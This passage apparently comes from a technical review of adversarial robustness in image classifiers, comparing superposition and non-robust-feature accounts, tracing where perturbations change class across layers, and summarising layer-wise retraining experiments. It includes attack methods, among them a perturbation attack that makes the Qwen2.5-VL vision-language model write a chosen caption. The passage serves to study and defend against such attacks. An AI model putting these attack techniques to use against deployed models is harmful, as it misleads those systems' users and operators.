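Stevinson and colleagues also derived a formula for the best attack from class j to class k. The perturbation should be proportional to Vᵀ(w(k) − w(j)), where V is the matrix from the input to the narrow layer and w holds the final weights for a class. The perturbations PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this direction. However, the formula is the gradient of the score difference, so it would also hold in a linear network without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, likewise notes that the formula doesn't establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

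### Evidence from image classifiers

Nobody knows all the features in a real classifier, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's representation from a few directions chosen from a long list. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet-18 with different amounts of adversarial training. The more robust versions had representations that were easier to rebuild, which Gorton and Lewis interpreted as a sign of less superposition.

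They also counted how many of these directions were active for clean and attacked images. At the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under FGSM. Interference would produce an increase like the one under PGD, but an autoencoder may also use more directions for any representation unlike those it was trained on.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found a less consistent pattern when they used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many units a layer would need to store its features without interference. Adversarial training tended to raise this number for simple tasks in networks with plenty of capacity, and to lower it for harder tasks or smaller networks. The number could rise even as the network became more robust, which contradicts the simple prediction that robustness requires less superposition.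 Interference could still be a cause, because a network could store more features and still arrange them so that their overlaps do less harm.

### Do the two answers conflict?

Both explanations can be true, because one is about patterns in the data and the other is about how a network stores them. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the same feature could be robust or fragile, depending on how much its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the class.

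*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) combined the two accounts in a small reconstruction network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which stood for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity tested, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels. The design made this outcome likely, because the strong features were 30 times as large, so dropping a weak one added only about 1/900 as much squared error as dropping a strong one. The network also did not classify anything.

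The accounts differ over what a perturbation contains. A perturbation that turned a dog into a cat purely through interference could be a mixture of features unrelated to cats outside that network. A new network trained on such mixtures should fail on ordinary photographs of cats. The networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on relabelled images did not fail, so interference between unrelated features can't be the whole explanation. Gorton and Lewis respond that adversarial perturbations combine parts of useful circuits, but in saying so they concede much of the feature account.

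The transfer of attacks between networks doesn't settle which account is correct, because similar data would lead to transfer under either one. In Stevinson and colleagues' small networks, attacks transferred 5% of the time when the input features were independent, and 98% of the time when patterns in the data forced different networks to arrange their features similarly.

Stevinson and colleagues ran a more direct test on vision transformers, keeping the data (CIFAR-10) fixed and varying the number of units just before the final scores. As they increased it from 2 to 10, the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. But accuracy under PGD with a limit of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. They took this as evidence that the weakness isn't simply a lack of capacity. It also suggests that overlap in this layer is not the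 main reason these classifiers are vulnerable.

The cause could be non-robust features, or it could be superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment did not change. Telling these apart would require reducing superposition throughout a real classifier without changing its training data, and Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing so.

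## At which layers does the representation change class?

Papernot and McDaniel expected the representation of an altered image to move gradually from the correct class to a wrong one as it passes through the layers. In trained networks, the measured change ranges from mostly complete by the halfway point to visible only in the last few layers. The experiments used different networks, attacks and readouts, any of which can shift the result. Almost all the attacks targeted only the network's final output, so changing the class read from an earlier layer did not in itself help the attacker.

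### Neighbours from the wrong class

Papernot and McDaniel measured an input's ambiguity at each layer by counting the classes among its 75 nearest neighbours. In the lower layers, altered traffic signs were more ambiguous than clean ones. The count fell with depth for both, so the ambiguity was greatest near the input.

The count also doesn't show which class had the most neighbours. Combining the neighbours from all layers and checking how often they favour the true class gives a better idea. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change that works, the network classified 3.0% of the signs correctly, but the combined neighbours gave the right class for 74.5%. Under BIM, which could change every pixel value by up to 0.1, the figures were 6.5% and 13.6%. So the combined neighbours usually still favoured the true class after very small changes, even though the network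 was nearly always wrong, but usually did not after larger changes.

*Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* reports accuracy at individual layers of VGG16, which has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. At each layer tested, an image was assigned the class of its nearest neighbour among 200 training images per class. The dataset was probably MNIST, because the paper doesn't name it beside the figures but reports the same final accuracy under FGSM in its MNIST results. Both attacks limited the perturbation to 0.3.

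| Images | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 13 | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.5% | 98.9% | 98.2% | 96.8% | 99.5% |
| FGSM | 69.2% | 44.5% | 26.4% | 23.3% | 19.9% |
| PGD | – | 18.5% | 7.6% | 4.8% | 3.9% |

Under FGSM, accuracy was 26 points below the clean figure at layer 4, 54 points below at layer 7 and 72 points below at layer 10, and it barely changed after that. This decline is the most direct evidence of a gradual change, but accuracy is an average, so each digit could still have switched class in a single step. Under PGD, more than four fifths of the digits already had a neighbour from a wrong class by layer 7, so most of the change took place in the first half of the network. The perturbation limit of 0.3 is nearly ten times the usual 8/255, and a perturbation that large can alter even simple features considerably.

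*On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023), which studies how training clusters each class's representations around a single point, reports a similar result using nearest neighbours. Early layers of normally trained networks remained robust, but robustness fell quickly from layer to layer.

### Probes that change only at the end

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, found that the representation changes class in much later layers. They adapted a ResNet-152, a 152-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, to CIFAR-10 and trained linear probes on its intermediate layers. They then attacked the final output on 128 images, targeting a wrong class for each with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

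On clean images, the probes became more accurate with depth. On altered images, they were only slightly less accurate than on clean ones until the very last layers, where their accuracy fell sharply. The average probability of the target class also rose only in those layers. For example, when the network classified an altered photograph of a dog as a car, most of the probes still classified it as a dog.

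We can infer more about individual images from a sharp change in an average than from a smooth one. If many images had switched to the target class in the middle layers, the average probability of that class would have risen there. So by this readout, the typical image in this network did not move gradually towards the target class.

However, the probes can't show when the outcome became inevitable. Each layer computes its output from the layer before it, so the representation in a middle layer already contains everything that makes the network return "car". The probe at that layer doesn't detect this because it was trained on clean images and relies on the features that separate clean dogs from clean cars. The perturbation can lie in directions that hardly affect the probe but that the remaining layers amplify. The same thing happened in the small linear network that doubled v at each layer,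 where the nearest neighbour changed only at the last step.

The representation can therefore change class late even if the perturbation grows steadily from the first layer onwards. A late change is harder to reconcile with the 2018 drawing, in which the neighbours of an altered panda image change from pandas to school buses partway through the network.

### Fooling one layer at a time

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attacked the probes at layers 0, 10, 27, 43 and 53, making 512 adversarial images for each, again with a limit of 8/255. Every attack reduced accuracy to zero at the layer it targeted, but its effect was mostly limited to nearby layers. Attacks on early or middle layers didn't fool probes outside their own group, and attacks on late layers left the early and middle probes mostly correct. The boundaries between these three groups were rough.

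When the probe at layer 27 misclassified an image, the later layers usually still assigned it the right class. Crossing into the wrong class in the middle of the network was therefore not enough to cause a wrong output, and it wasn't necessary for one either.

One reason may be that a probe is a separate classifier with its own weights. An attacker can exploit those weights by changing the representation in a direction that the rest of the network ignores. We then learn about a weakness in the probe, but little about what the layer passes on. Fort and Lakshminarayanan interpreted the result as a property of the layers, whose mistakes under attack are only weakly related, and based a defence on it. Both interpretations fit the measurements, because every readout they attacked was a linear probe.

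### Where the perturbation grows

Class readouts can miss a change that hasn't yet reached a boundary, so other experimenters measured how far the representation had moved. Steinberg and Munro did this at ten points in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 in *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks* (2022). They divided the distance between an image's clean and altered representations by the average distance between the representations of two different images at the same point. A value of 1 means the altered image's representation is as far from the original's as a different image's would be on average.

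Steinberg and Munro used 9,267 test images that the network classified correctly and kept only the attacks that succeeded. FGSM and BIM could change each pixel value by at most 3/255, and Carlini and Wagner's attack minimised the l2 norm. The average distance, whether Euclidean or cosine, mostly grew with depth for all three attacks. It grew most smoothly under BIM. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed the hidden layers least.

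FGSM and Carlini and Wagner's attack also produced sudden jumps, but these came after the network had computed its scores. The last measuring point contains a 1 for the predicted class and a 0 for every other class, so any successful attack produces the same large change there, even if the wrong class's score is only slightly higher. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, the jump came at this step. We would expect this from an attack that stops soon after crossing the decision boundary, and it isn't evidence of a sudden change in a hidden layer.

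*A Few Large Shifts* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about growth. It covers ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-11 and VGG-13 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with attacks by FGSM, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's method and AutoAttack. For each pair of consecutive stages k and k + 1, it computes the amplification

A(k) = d(k+1) / d(k), where d(k) = ‖change at stage k‖² / number of units at stage k,

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. It then compares A(k) with a limit for harmless changes, the mean plus three standard deviations under random cropping, horizontal flipping and random noise.

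At least one step exceeded its limit for 87.5% of the attacked images, compared with 3.6% of the harmlessly changed ones. The rate varied by attack, from 99.9% for PGD and 93.9% for FGSM to about 80% for AutoAttack and 76% for Carlini and Wagner's method. In about a quarter of the Carlini and Wagner images, therefore, the change never grew faster than a harmless one might. Crops and flips alter many pixels substantially, which leaves less room for later growth, so noise of the same size as the attack would make a stricter comparison.

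The paper also reports that the largest amplification made up on average 70% of the sum of the amplifications at all steps.

| Dataset | Networks | Step that was most often the largest | Average share of the largest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | Last hidden layer to scores | 90%, 76% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11, VGG-13 | Last hidden layer to scores | 67%, 63% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | Third to fourth residual stage | 60%, 51% |
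| CIFAR-100 | VGG-11, VGG-13 | Fourth to fifth convolutional stage | 80%, 78% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | Third to fourth residual stage | 76%, 71% |
| ImageNet | VGG-11, VGG-13 | Pixels to first convolutional stage | 53%, 78% |

These shares exaggerate how sudden the growth is, because the amplifications multiply rather than add. Suppose seven steps each double d and an eighth multiplies it by 14. The eighth step accounts for half of the total when the factors are added (14 of 28), but the other seven together multiply d by 128.

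The number of units also affects d. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the last hidden layer has 512 units and there are ten scores. Even if the l2 norm of the change were the same in both, d would increase by a factor of about 51 from the hidden layer to the scores. On CIFAR-100, with 100 scores, the factor would be about 5, and on ImageNet, with 1,000, d would fall by about half. This may be why the step to the scores was usually the largest on CIFAR-10 but not on the other two datasets.

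Steinberg and Munro measured the same step in the same type of network on CIFAR-10 and found that the average distance fell. Their attacks were weaker, but the way each study adjusts for differences between layers could explain the contradiction by itself. This problem affects the comparison with harmless changes in *A Few Large Shifts* less, because a layer's scale or number of units affects attacked images and harmlessly changed ones alike. The comparison is good evidence that attacks usually cause abnormal growth somewhere, but the 70% figure and the locations in the table are much less certain. The paper says its hypothesis depends on the setting.

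Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, asked instead where in a network an altered image stops looking like normal data. They used a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet, a network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. The images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house numbers. At the end of each block of layers, they trained an autoencoder to compress and rebuild the representations of clean images. A large reconstruction error marks a representation as unusual.

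They then trained a classifier to tell clean images from altered ones using the autoencoders' results, and checked which layers contributed most. The layer after the first block contributed most for FGSM, while the last two blocks were more useful for the other attacks. Representations altered by PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, or DeepFool (which also looks for a small change) resembled normal data through several layers and stood out only near the end.

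PGD changed the nearest neighbours in early layers of VGG16, but in these networks it went undetected until later layers. The different datasets and perturbation sizes may explain some of this, but nearest neighbours and autoencoders also measure different things. If a dog's representation moves in among those of cats, its nearest neighbours are in the wrong class, but an autoencoder trained on dogs and cats would not flag it as abnormal. The autoencoder would flag a representation that has moved away from all the training images, even if its nearest neighbours are still dogs.

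### Vision transformers

Since the early 2020s, many image models have been vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Their layers mix information between tokens, and the final classifier usually takes one extra token, the class token, as its input.

*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) compared 500 ImageNet photographs with altered versions in a 12-layer transformer, with layers numbered 0 to 11. Its unusual attack changed each photograph until its final class token closely matched that of an image from a randomly chosen class.

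The class tokens of the clean and altered photographs were very similar in layers 0 to 2, diverged gradually in layers 3 to 8, and diverged sharply in layers 9 to 11. In those last layers, the altered photograph's token also became more similar to the target's. However, the attack directly optimizes for a match in the final layer, which may make the late change more pronounced.

The high similarity in the first layers is also of limited informative value, because a class token starts as the same learned vector for every image, so even two unrelated photographs will have similar class tokens at first. Patch tokens are more informative here because they come from the image itself. In layers 0 to 2, between 80% and 100% of patch tokens had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their clean versions, and they too moved further away in the later layers.

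Early class tokens also predict the class poorly. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) trained linear classifiers on the class tokens of a 12-block transformer and found that the tokens from blocks 9 to 12 separated the classes best. *Self-Ensembling Vision Transformer (SEViT) for Robust Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that intermediate class tokens did not separate classes of medical images well enough, but that the patch tokens contained useful information. It also found that attacks strongly affected the tokens of later blocks and left those of the first blocks relatively unchanged.

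Another method, the logit lens, applies the network's own final classifier to every layer, so no new probe has to be trained. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses it on the class token to find the layer at which the correct answer first appears.

Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupted but Correct*, used the logit lens on attacks against Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model in which a vision transformer encodes an image and a 28-layer language model then writes text about it. They altered 200 photographs by up to 16/255 to make the model write "A coconut." and tracked how "coconut" ranked among the 152,064 words and word fragments in the model's vocabulary.

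For the 38 photographs where the attack made the model write "coconut", the word ranked on average 5,724 places higher than for the clean photographs at the point where the image enters the language model, and 3,754 places higher at the last layer. For a sample of 50 photographs where the attack failed, the word ranked 3,619 places higher than for the clean photographs at the entry point but 1,580 places lower at the last layer, with the reversal around layers 15 to 18.

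In Arokiaraj and colleagues' measurements, the gain shrank in both groups of photographs, although they describe the language model as amplifying the attack on the susceptible ones. They tested a single model with one target caption, and the measurements don't establish which layers caused the reversal. The result is still a counterexample to the idea that a perturbation must keep growing as it passes through more layers.

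### Attack, readout and architecture

For attacks close to the usual limits on perturbation size, these results are better evidence that the perturbation grows gradually than that the class changes gradually. The perturbation grew over much of the network in Steinberg and Munro's ResNet-18 and began to show in the middle layers of Islam and colleagues' transformer. But the probes' predictions in the ResNet-152 changed class only near the end of the network. Most of the measurements in which nearest neighbours change class early used larger perturbations.

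The size of the perturbation probably explains much of this difference. The traffic-sign results are the best evidence, because the network and the readout were the same for each attack. The neighbours mostly kept the true class under the attack that makes the smallest changes, and mostly lost it under BIM with a limit of 0.1. An attacker who can make large changes can push an image far past the decision boundary, so even the early representations may be closer to another class. With a small limit, the image may barely cross the boundary by the last layer.

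An attack's success rate does not reliably predict how early the change appears. FGSM is the weakest of the common white-box attacks, but Wójcik and colleagues could detect it earliest. FGSM changes every pixel value by the full permitted amount, whether or not that helps. Much of this change may be useless for fooling the classifier but still detectable in early layers. In the VGG16 experiment, PGD changed the nearest neighbours sooner than FGSM did under the same limit, as expected if it uses the permitted amount more effectively.

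The choice between neighbours and probes also matters, but it can't easily explain why the neighbours in VGG16 changed early while the probes in the ResNet-152 changed late. A linear probe can rely on a few faint units, so a small perturbation aimed at those units should change the probe before it changes the neighbours.

Architecture is another possible reason. VGG16 replaces its representation at every layer, whereas a residual network only adds to it, so evidence of the original class can survive until the additions outweigh it. In the transformer that Islam and colleagues studied, the representations after the residual connections stayed more similar to their clean versions than the outputs of the individual components did, even in late layers. The last few layers are also a much smaller fraction of a 152-layer network than of a 16-layer one.

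*A Few Large Shifts* applies the same attacks and measure to VGG and residual networks, which allows a fairer comparison of the architectures. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the growth was usually largest near the end of both kinds of network. On ImageNet, it was largest at the first stage in the VGG networks and at the last residual stage in the others. The effect of architecture can therefore vary by dataset, though where the growth is largest depends on how the paper adjusts for each layer's size.

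## Are early layers the source of the weakness or a protection against it?

When researchers retrained some layers of a network and left the others alone, adversarial training of only the last layers produced little or no robustness. Adversarially trained later layers could, however, make up for a few normally trained layers at the start. Retraining is a better test of which layers need repair than probing. Probe results might suggest that only the last layers need it, because probes on most layers of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's ResNet-152 still gave an altered photograph its true class.

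### Retraining one block at a time

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, divided VGG and ResNet classifiers into six blocks at the points where the network reduces the resolution of its representation. They trained a whole network normally, reset some of the blocks to random weights, and retrained only those blocks on adversarial examples. They also did the reverse, starting from an adversarially trained network and retraining some blocks normally. In most experiments they retrained either all the blocks before a chosen point or all the blocks after it.

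On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, adversarially retraining the early blocks of a normal network made it much more robust, but retraining only the late blocks did not. Normal retraining of just the first two blocks removed an adversarially trained network's robustness and barely changed its clean accuracy. When Siddiqui and Breuel moved the boundary between early and late layers through a ResNet-18 one layer at a time, the first layer brought the largest gain in robustness, and the gains levelled off after about seven layers.

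They also tried every combination of blocks in the ResNet-18, because a single cut-off can't show whether some mixture of early and late blocks would work better. The median robust accuracy dropped whenever the first blocks were normally trained. They concluded that retraining the early layers is necessary and sufficient for robustness.

The middle blocks mattered more on larger images. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255, the second, third and fourth blocks after the initial layer were also dominant. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that the first blocks are too small to provide robustness on such a large dataset, because most of the network's weights are in later blocks.

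### The order of training matters

*Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness* (Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow, 2022) uses nearly the same design on CIFAR-10 and reports the accuracy at every cut-off. Its ResNet has 17 convolutional layers, excluding those on shortcuts, and its VGG has 13. The paper tests both with 100-step PGD and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Training of the whole network | ResNet, clean | ResNet, robust | VGG, clean | VGG, robust |
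|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.53% | 0% | 92.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 84.01% | 48.38% | 79.91% | 42.46% |

Bakiskan and colleagues first trained the whole network one way, then froze one part, reset the other and retrained it the other way. A network with normal early layers and adversarially trained later ones can therefore come about in two ways, depending on which part trained last. The robust accuracies are very different:

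| Normally trained early layers | Later layers trained last | Early layers trained last |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, first 5 | 43.10% | 0.21% |
| ResNet, first 9 | 17.45% | 0.00% |
| ResNet, first 13 | Failed to learn | 0.05% |
| VGG, first 2 | 33.45% | 0.01% |
| VGG, first 4 | Failed to learn | 0.00% |
| VGG, first 7 | Failed to learn | 0.00% |

The 43.10% result is hard to reconcile with the claim that early layers must go through adversarial training. When Bakiskan and colleagues used adversarial training for both parts, with the same cut-off, the ResNet reached 47.53%, so training five layers normally lowered the result by less than five points. The later layers could compensate because adversarial training attacks the complete network, so they learned to withstand attacks that passed through the frozen early layers.

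In the opposite order, the early layers were trained on clean images while the robust layers above them stayed frozen. Because this stage included no attacks, the early layers could pass fragile patterns to the layers above, and the network lost its robustness.

The reverse arrangement has adversarially trained early layers and normal later ones:

| Adversarially trained early layers | Later layers trained last | Early layers trained last |
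|---|---|---|
| ResNet, first 5 | 1.43% | 13.58% |
| ResNet, first 9 | 12.47% | 29.83% |
| ResNet, first 13 | 29.34% | 45.81% |
| VGG, first 2 | 1.77% | 9.95% |
| VGG, first 4 | 12.65% | 16.10% |
| VGG, first 7 | 27.11% | 39.34% |

Some figures in the right-hand column are misleadingly high. The ResNet with 13.58% robust accuracy had only 16.98% clean accuracy, and the VGG with 9.95% was at chance level for ten classes. Five robust layers beneath a frozen normal network were therefore not enough here. With 13 retrained layers, clean accuracy was 78.61% and robust accuracy was close to that of full adversarial training. Siddiqui and Breuel found that gains levelled off after far fewer layers, perhaps because they trained for longer and included clean images in every batch.

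The strongest evidence that the early layers matter for robustness comes from normally retraining different parts of the robust ResNet. Retraining the first five layers cut its robust accuracy from 48.38% to 0.21%, although those layers contain only about 1% of the weights in a ResNet of this size. Retraining everything after layer 13, which is about three quarters of the weights, left robust accuracy at 29.34%.

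Bakiskan and colleagues rely more on the loss under attack than on accuracy, because accuracy stays near zero until many layers are robust. With five robust early layers and normal later ones, the ResNet's loss was 19.8, compared with 44.2 when all layers were normal. But the first robust layers mostly made the network less confident in its mistakes. For a badly misclassified image, the cross-entropy is close to the gap between the winning score and the true class's score, so halving every score would roughly halve the loss without correcting any images.

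### Changing a single layer

Bakiskan and colleagues also retrained one layer at a time and froze all the others. In the adversarially trained ResNet, normal retraining of the first convolutional layer reduced robust accuracy to 14.09%, compared with 24.76% for the first layer of the third stage and 39.17% for the last convolutional layer. The VGG was most sensitive to retraining of its second layer, which reduced robust accuracy to 2.14%.

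Adversarially retraining any single layer of a normal network never raised its robust accuracy above about 10%, which is the level of guessing. One robust layer therefore isn't enough to make a network robust, even though one fragile layer can undo most of a network's robustness.

A layer's type matters as well as its depth. The first batch normalisation layer of a ResNet like this one has only 128 trainable numbers, a scale and a shift for each of 64 channels, yet retraining them with standard, non-adversarial training reduced robust accuracy to 34.92%. *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness* (Zeise and Vlaar) studies these layers with a similar method of partial adversarial training.

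Bakiskan and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and the results for neighbouring cut-offs vary somewhat, so differences of one or two points mean little. This variation is far too small to explain the gap between 43.10% and 0.21%.

### How the class can survive in layers that need repair

An early representation can still fit the right class while passing on the change that makes the network misclassify the input. Suppose the early layers turn a photograph into two numbers, one for shape and one for texture. A typical dog gives (1, 0.1) and a typical cat gives (−1, −0.1). The later layers add ten times the texture number to the shape number and return "dog" if the result is positive.

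If an attacker can change each number by up to 0.2, the dog can become (0.8, −0.1). That point is still 0.28 from the typical dog and 1.8 from the typical cat, so a nearest-neighbour readout returns "dog". But the later layers compute 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the network returns "cat".

Retraining the later layers adversarially can solve this, because they can then ignore texture and use shape alone. The altered dog then scores 0.8. This case corresponds to the ResNet with five normal layers and 43.10% robust accuracy.

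Suppose we also freeze the layer that adds the two numbers. The layers after it receive only the sum, which an attacker can move anywhere between −0.2 and 4.2 for the dog and between −4.2 and 0.2 for the cat. The attacker can make both sums zero, and then the later layers must give the same output for both animals.

The objection that late layers can't undo what early layers have let through therefore holds only if two images of different classes have permitted perturbations that lead to the same representation at some layer. In that case, nothing after that layer can classify both images correctly under every attack. If no such pair exists, a robust classifier on top of that layer is possible in principle, although training may not find it. This fits the results from Bakiskan and colleagues' networks, where the later layers worked with a few normal layers beneath them but failed with more.

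The example also fits the experiments in which the normal part trained last. If the frozen later layers use only the first number, normal training can make the early layers put the sum of shape and texture there, because texture improves accuracy on clean images. If robust early layers only reduce texture to a tenth of its size, normal later layers can multiply it by 100 and recover the fragile classifier. Each additional robust layer can remove more of the texture, which would explain why the ResNet's robust accuracy rose from 1.43% to 12.47% and 29.34% as the number of robust layers grew.

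So the repair can come after the first layers, but it has to come before the network mixes fragile and robust evidence so thoroughly that later layers can't separate them. Nobody has shown that this mixing made training fail in the real networks. Bakiskan and colleagues think training failed because the perturbation grows so much in the frozen layers that the later layers can't learn from the result.

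### The perturbation-to-signal ratio

To follow this growth, Bakiskan and colleagues measured the perturbation-to-signal ratio at each layer. This is the same quantity as Khalooei and colleagues' relative change, but Bakiskan and colleagues used it to compare a normal network with an adversarially trained one.

In the normal network, the ratio grew sharply as the perturbation passed through the layers. Adversarial training limited this growth. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between the two networks widened quickly in the early layers and more slowly in later ones.

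A difference between two networks' early layers can have a large effect even if their later layers behave alike. If each of the first four layers doubles the relative change in one network and leaves it unchanged in the other, the change entering the fifth layer is 16 times as large in the first network. That ratio stays the same if the remaining layers amplify the change equally in both.

The ratio doesn't show whether the later layers use the directions in which the perturbation has grown. In the example with shape and texture, later layers that ignore texture are unaffected by any change to it. The measurement is consistent with Bakiskan and colleagues' explanation, but the ResNet with five normal early layers shows that later layers can learn to tolerate at least some of this growth.

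### Comparing whole sets of representations

Cianfarani, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, compared normal and robust networks with centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Instead of following one image, CKA checks whether a set of images has the same pattern of similarities in two representations. If X and Y each contain one row per image, with the average row subtracted, then

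CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ ),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value is 1 if the two sets have the same arrangement up to rotation and overall scale, and it is near 0 if the arrangements are unrelated.

Cianfarani and colleagues compared the representations of clean and altered images at each layer. In normal networks, the similarity stayed high in the early layers, up to the first third of the network on two subsets of ImageNet, but fell to nearly zero by the last layer. In adversarially trained networks, it stayed high until roughly the last ten layers.

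A network can misclassify images even when similarity is high. Cianfarani and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of only 44.2% on test images. In the example with dogs and cats, CKA between the clean and altered scores is 1 even if every dog scores −0.2 and every cat 0.2, because the dogs are still alike and unlike the cats. CKA also gives the most weight to directions in which the images vary most, so it can miss a small change in a direction that later layers amplify.

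This may explain why Siddiqui and Breuel saw large differences where Cianfarani and colleagues saw almost none. Siddiqui and Breuel treated the outputs of all filters at one image position as a feature vector, collected 100 vectors from each of 1,000 images, and plotted them in two dimensions. In a normal ResNet-50, the vectors from clean and altered images were already distributed substantially differently after the first block, and they hardly overlapped after the fourth. In adversarially trained networks, the two distributions nearly matched.

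An attack that shifted every image's features by the same amount could separate the clean vectors from the altered ones in such a plot, but it would not affect CKA, which subtracts the average from each set. The plots can also exaggerate distances, because they keep near neighbours together at the expense of the overall layout.

The lack of overlap after the fourth block also weakens Papernot and McDaniel's backward argument, in which they assume that a wrong output comes from a representation typical of the wrong class. Siddiqui and Breuel concluded that attacks on normally trained networks instead produce features that ordinary images don't have. Successful attacks seemed to imitate the features of another class only in adversarially trained networks.

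Adversarial training changes later layers as well as early ones. Cianfarani and colleagues found little similarity between how normal and robust networks of the same design represent the same clean images. In *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) found that the filters of robust and normal models differ most in the first convolutional layer and in the deepest layers. The first layer of the robust models consistently formed filters that can remove part of a perturbation.

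Much of the remaining problem also lies in the late layers. In Cianfarani and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, the first two blocks came close to their final state within ten passes through the training data, while later layers kept changing and overfitted. The robust network resisted attacks on 98.2% of its training images, more than twice the share for test images. Robust early layers therefore don't guarantee that the late layers will learn a rule that works on new images. Cianfarani and colleagues point out that these comparisons are only correlational.

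### Other interventions and newer models

Experiments with noise also suggest that early layers help protect the network. *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019), which adds adversarial noise to hidden layers during training, reports that shallow layers contribute more to robustness than deep ones and that adding noise to more layers doesn't always help. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) reports that noise in one of the first three layers of a convolutional network works better than noise in later layers. But every layer after the noisy one was retrained in that experiment, so placing the noise earlier also meant retraining more of the network, and either could explain the benefit.

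*IB-RAR* (2023) tested a penalty based on how much information a layer carries, applying it to selected layers of a VGG16 without adversarial training. Penalising late layers improved robustness more than penalising early ones. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, penalising the fifth convolutional block gave 16.83% accuracy under attack, compared with 6.44% for the fourth. Only penalties on the last four layers or blocks provided any robustness. These figures are far below what adversarial training achieves, so they show that a late change can help a little, but not that it can replace early robustness.

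Islam and colleagues ran the closest test on a more recent architecture, changing vision transformers without retraining them. They rated each unit's importance by multiplying its output by the gradient. They then reduced to a tenth the outputs of units that were among the most important for altered images but not for clean ones. On 100 classes of ImageNet, this raised a 12-layer transformer's accuracy under 100-step PGD from 11.7% to 71.3% and lowered its clean accuracy from 88.0% to 85.7%.

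Damping units in the first layer alone worked about as well as damping them in every layer. When Islam and colleagues started damping at the last layer and worked backwards, accuracy stayed near zero until they included much earlier layers, and it improved substantially once they reached layer 3 (the fourth layer, counting from zero). As in the ResNet, a repair could work without the first few layers, but not if it was applied only near the end.

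The 71.3% probably overstates the robustness of the repaired transformer. A perturbation that relies on a precise combination of early units may fail after almost any change to those units, and Islam and colleagues report no adaptive attack that takes the damping into account. They also acknowledge that their method might cause gradient masking. Their comparison with adversarial training is weak because the adversarially trained model learned from only a few hundred image pairs.

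Retraining may also work differently in transformers. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* reports that further training on corrupted images, such as blurred ones, changed the model's attention and how its answer develops across layers, but didn't fundamentally change the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. The model improved only on the kinds of corruption it was trained on. Blurring an image isn't a worst-case attack, though, so this result doesn't show whether adversarial training has to change a transformer's early layers.

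## Does checking early-layer features stop adversarial examples?

A defender can also leave the layers unchanged and check whether an input's early representation agrees with the network's prediction. Papernot and McDaniel's 2018 defence relies on such a check. It can work only if attackers can't easily give an image the early representation of another class. Another group had tested a similar condition in 2015.

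### Copying another image's representation

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, started with a source image and a guide image from a different class. They looked for a slightly altered version of the source whose representation at a chosen layer was as close as possible to the guide's. The objective was to minimise

‖h(ℓ) of the altered source − h(ℓ) of the guide‖²

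while changing no colour value by more than a fixed limit, usually 10 of the 255 steps. Class labels played no part in it.

Most of the experiments used ImageNet photographs and CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. Sabour and colleagues targeted the last hidden layer for 100 random pairs of images. The network never classified an altered image as the source's class, and it classified 95% of them as the guide's class.

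The altered image matched the guide far more closely in the last hidden layer than near the input. The table shows the altered image's average distance from the guide as a percentage of the source's original distance, so a perfect match would be 0%.

| Targeted layer | Limit of 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps | 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second convolutional layer | 79% | 66% | 57% | 45% |
| Last hidden layer | 32% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

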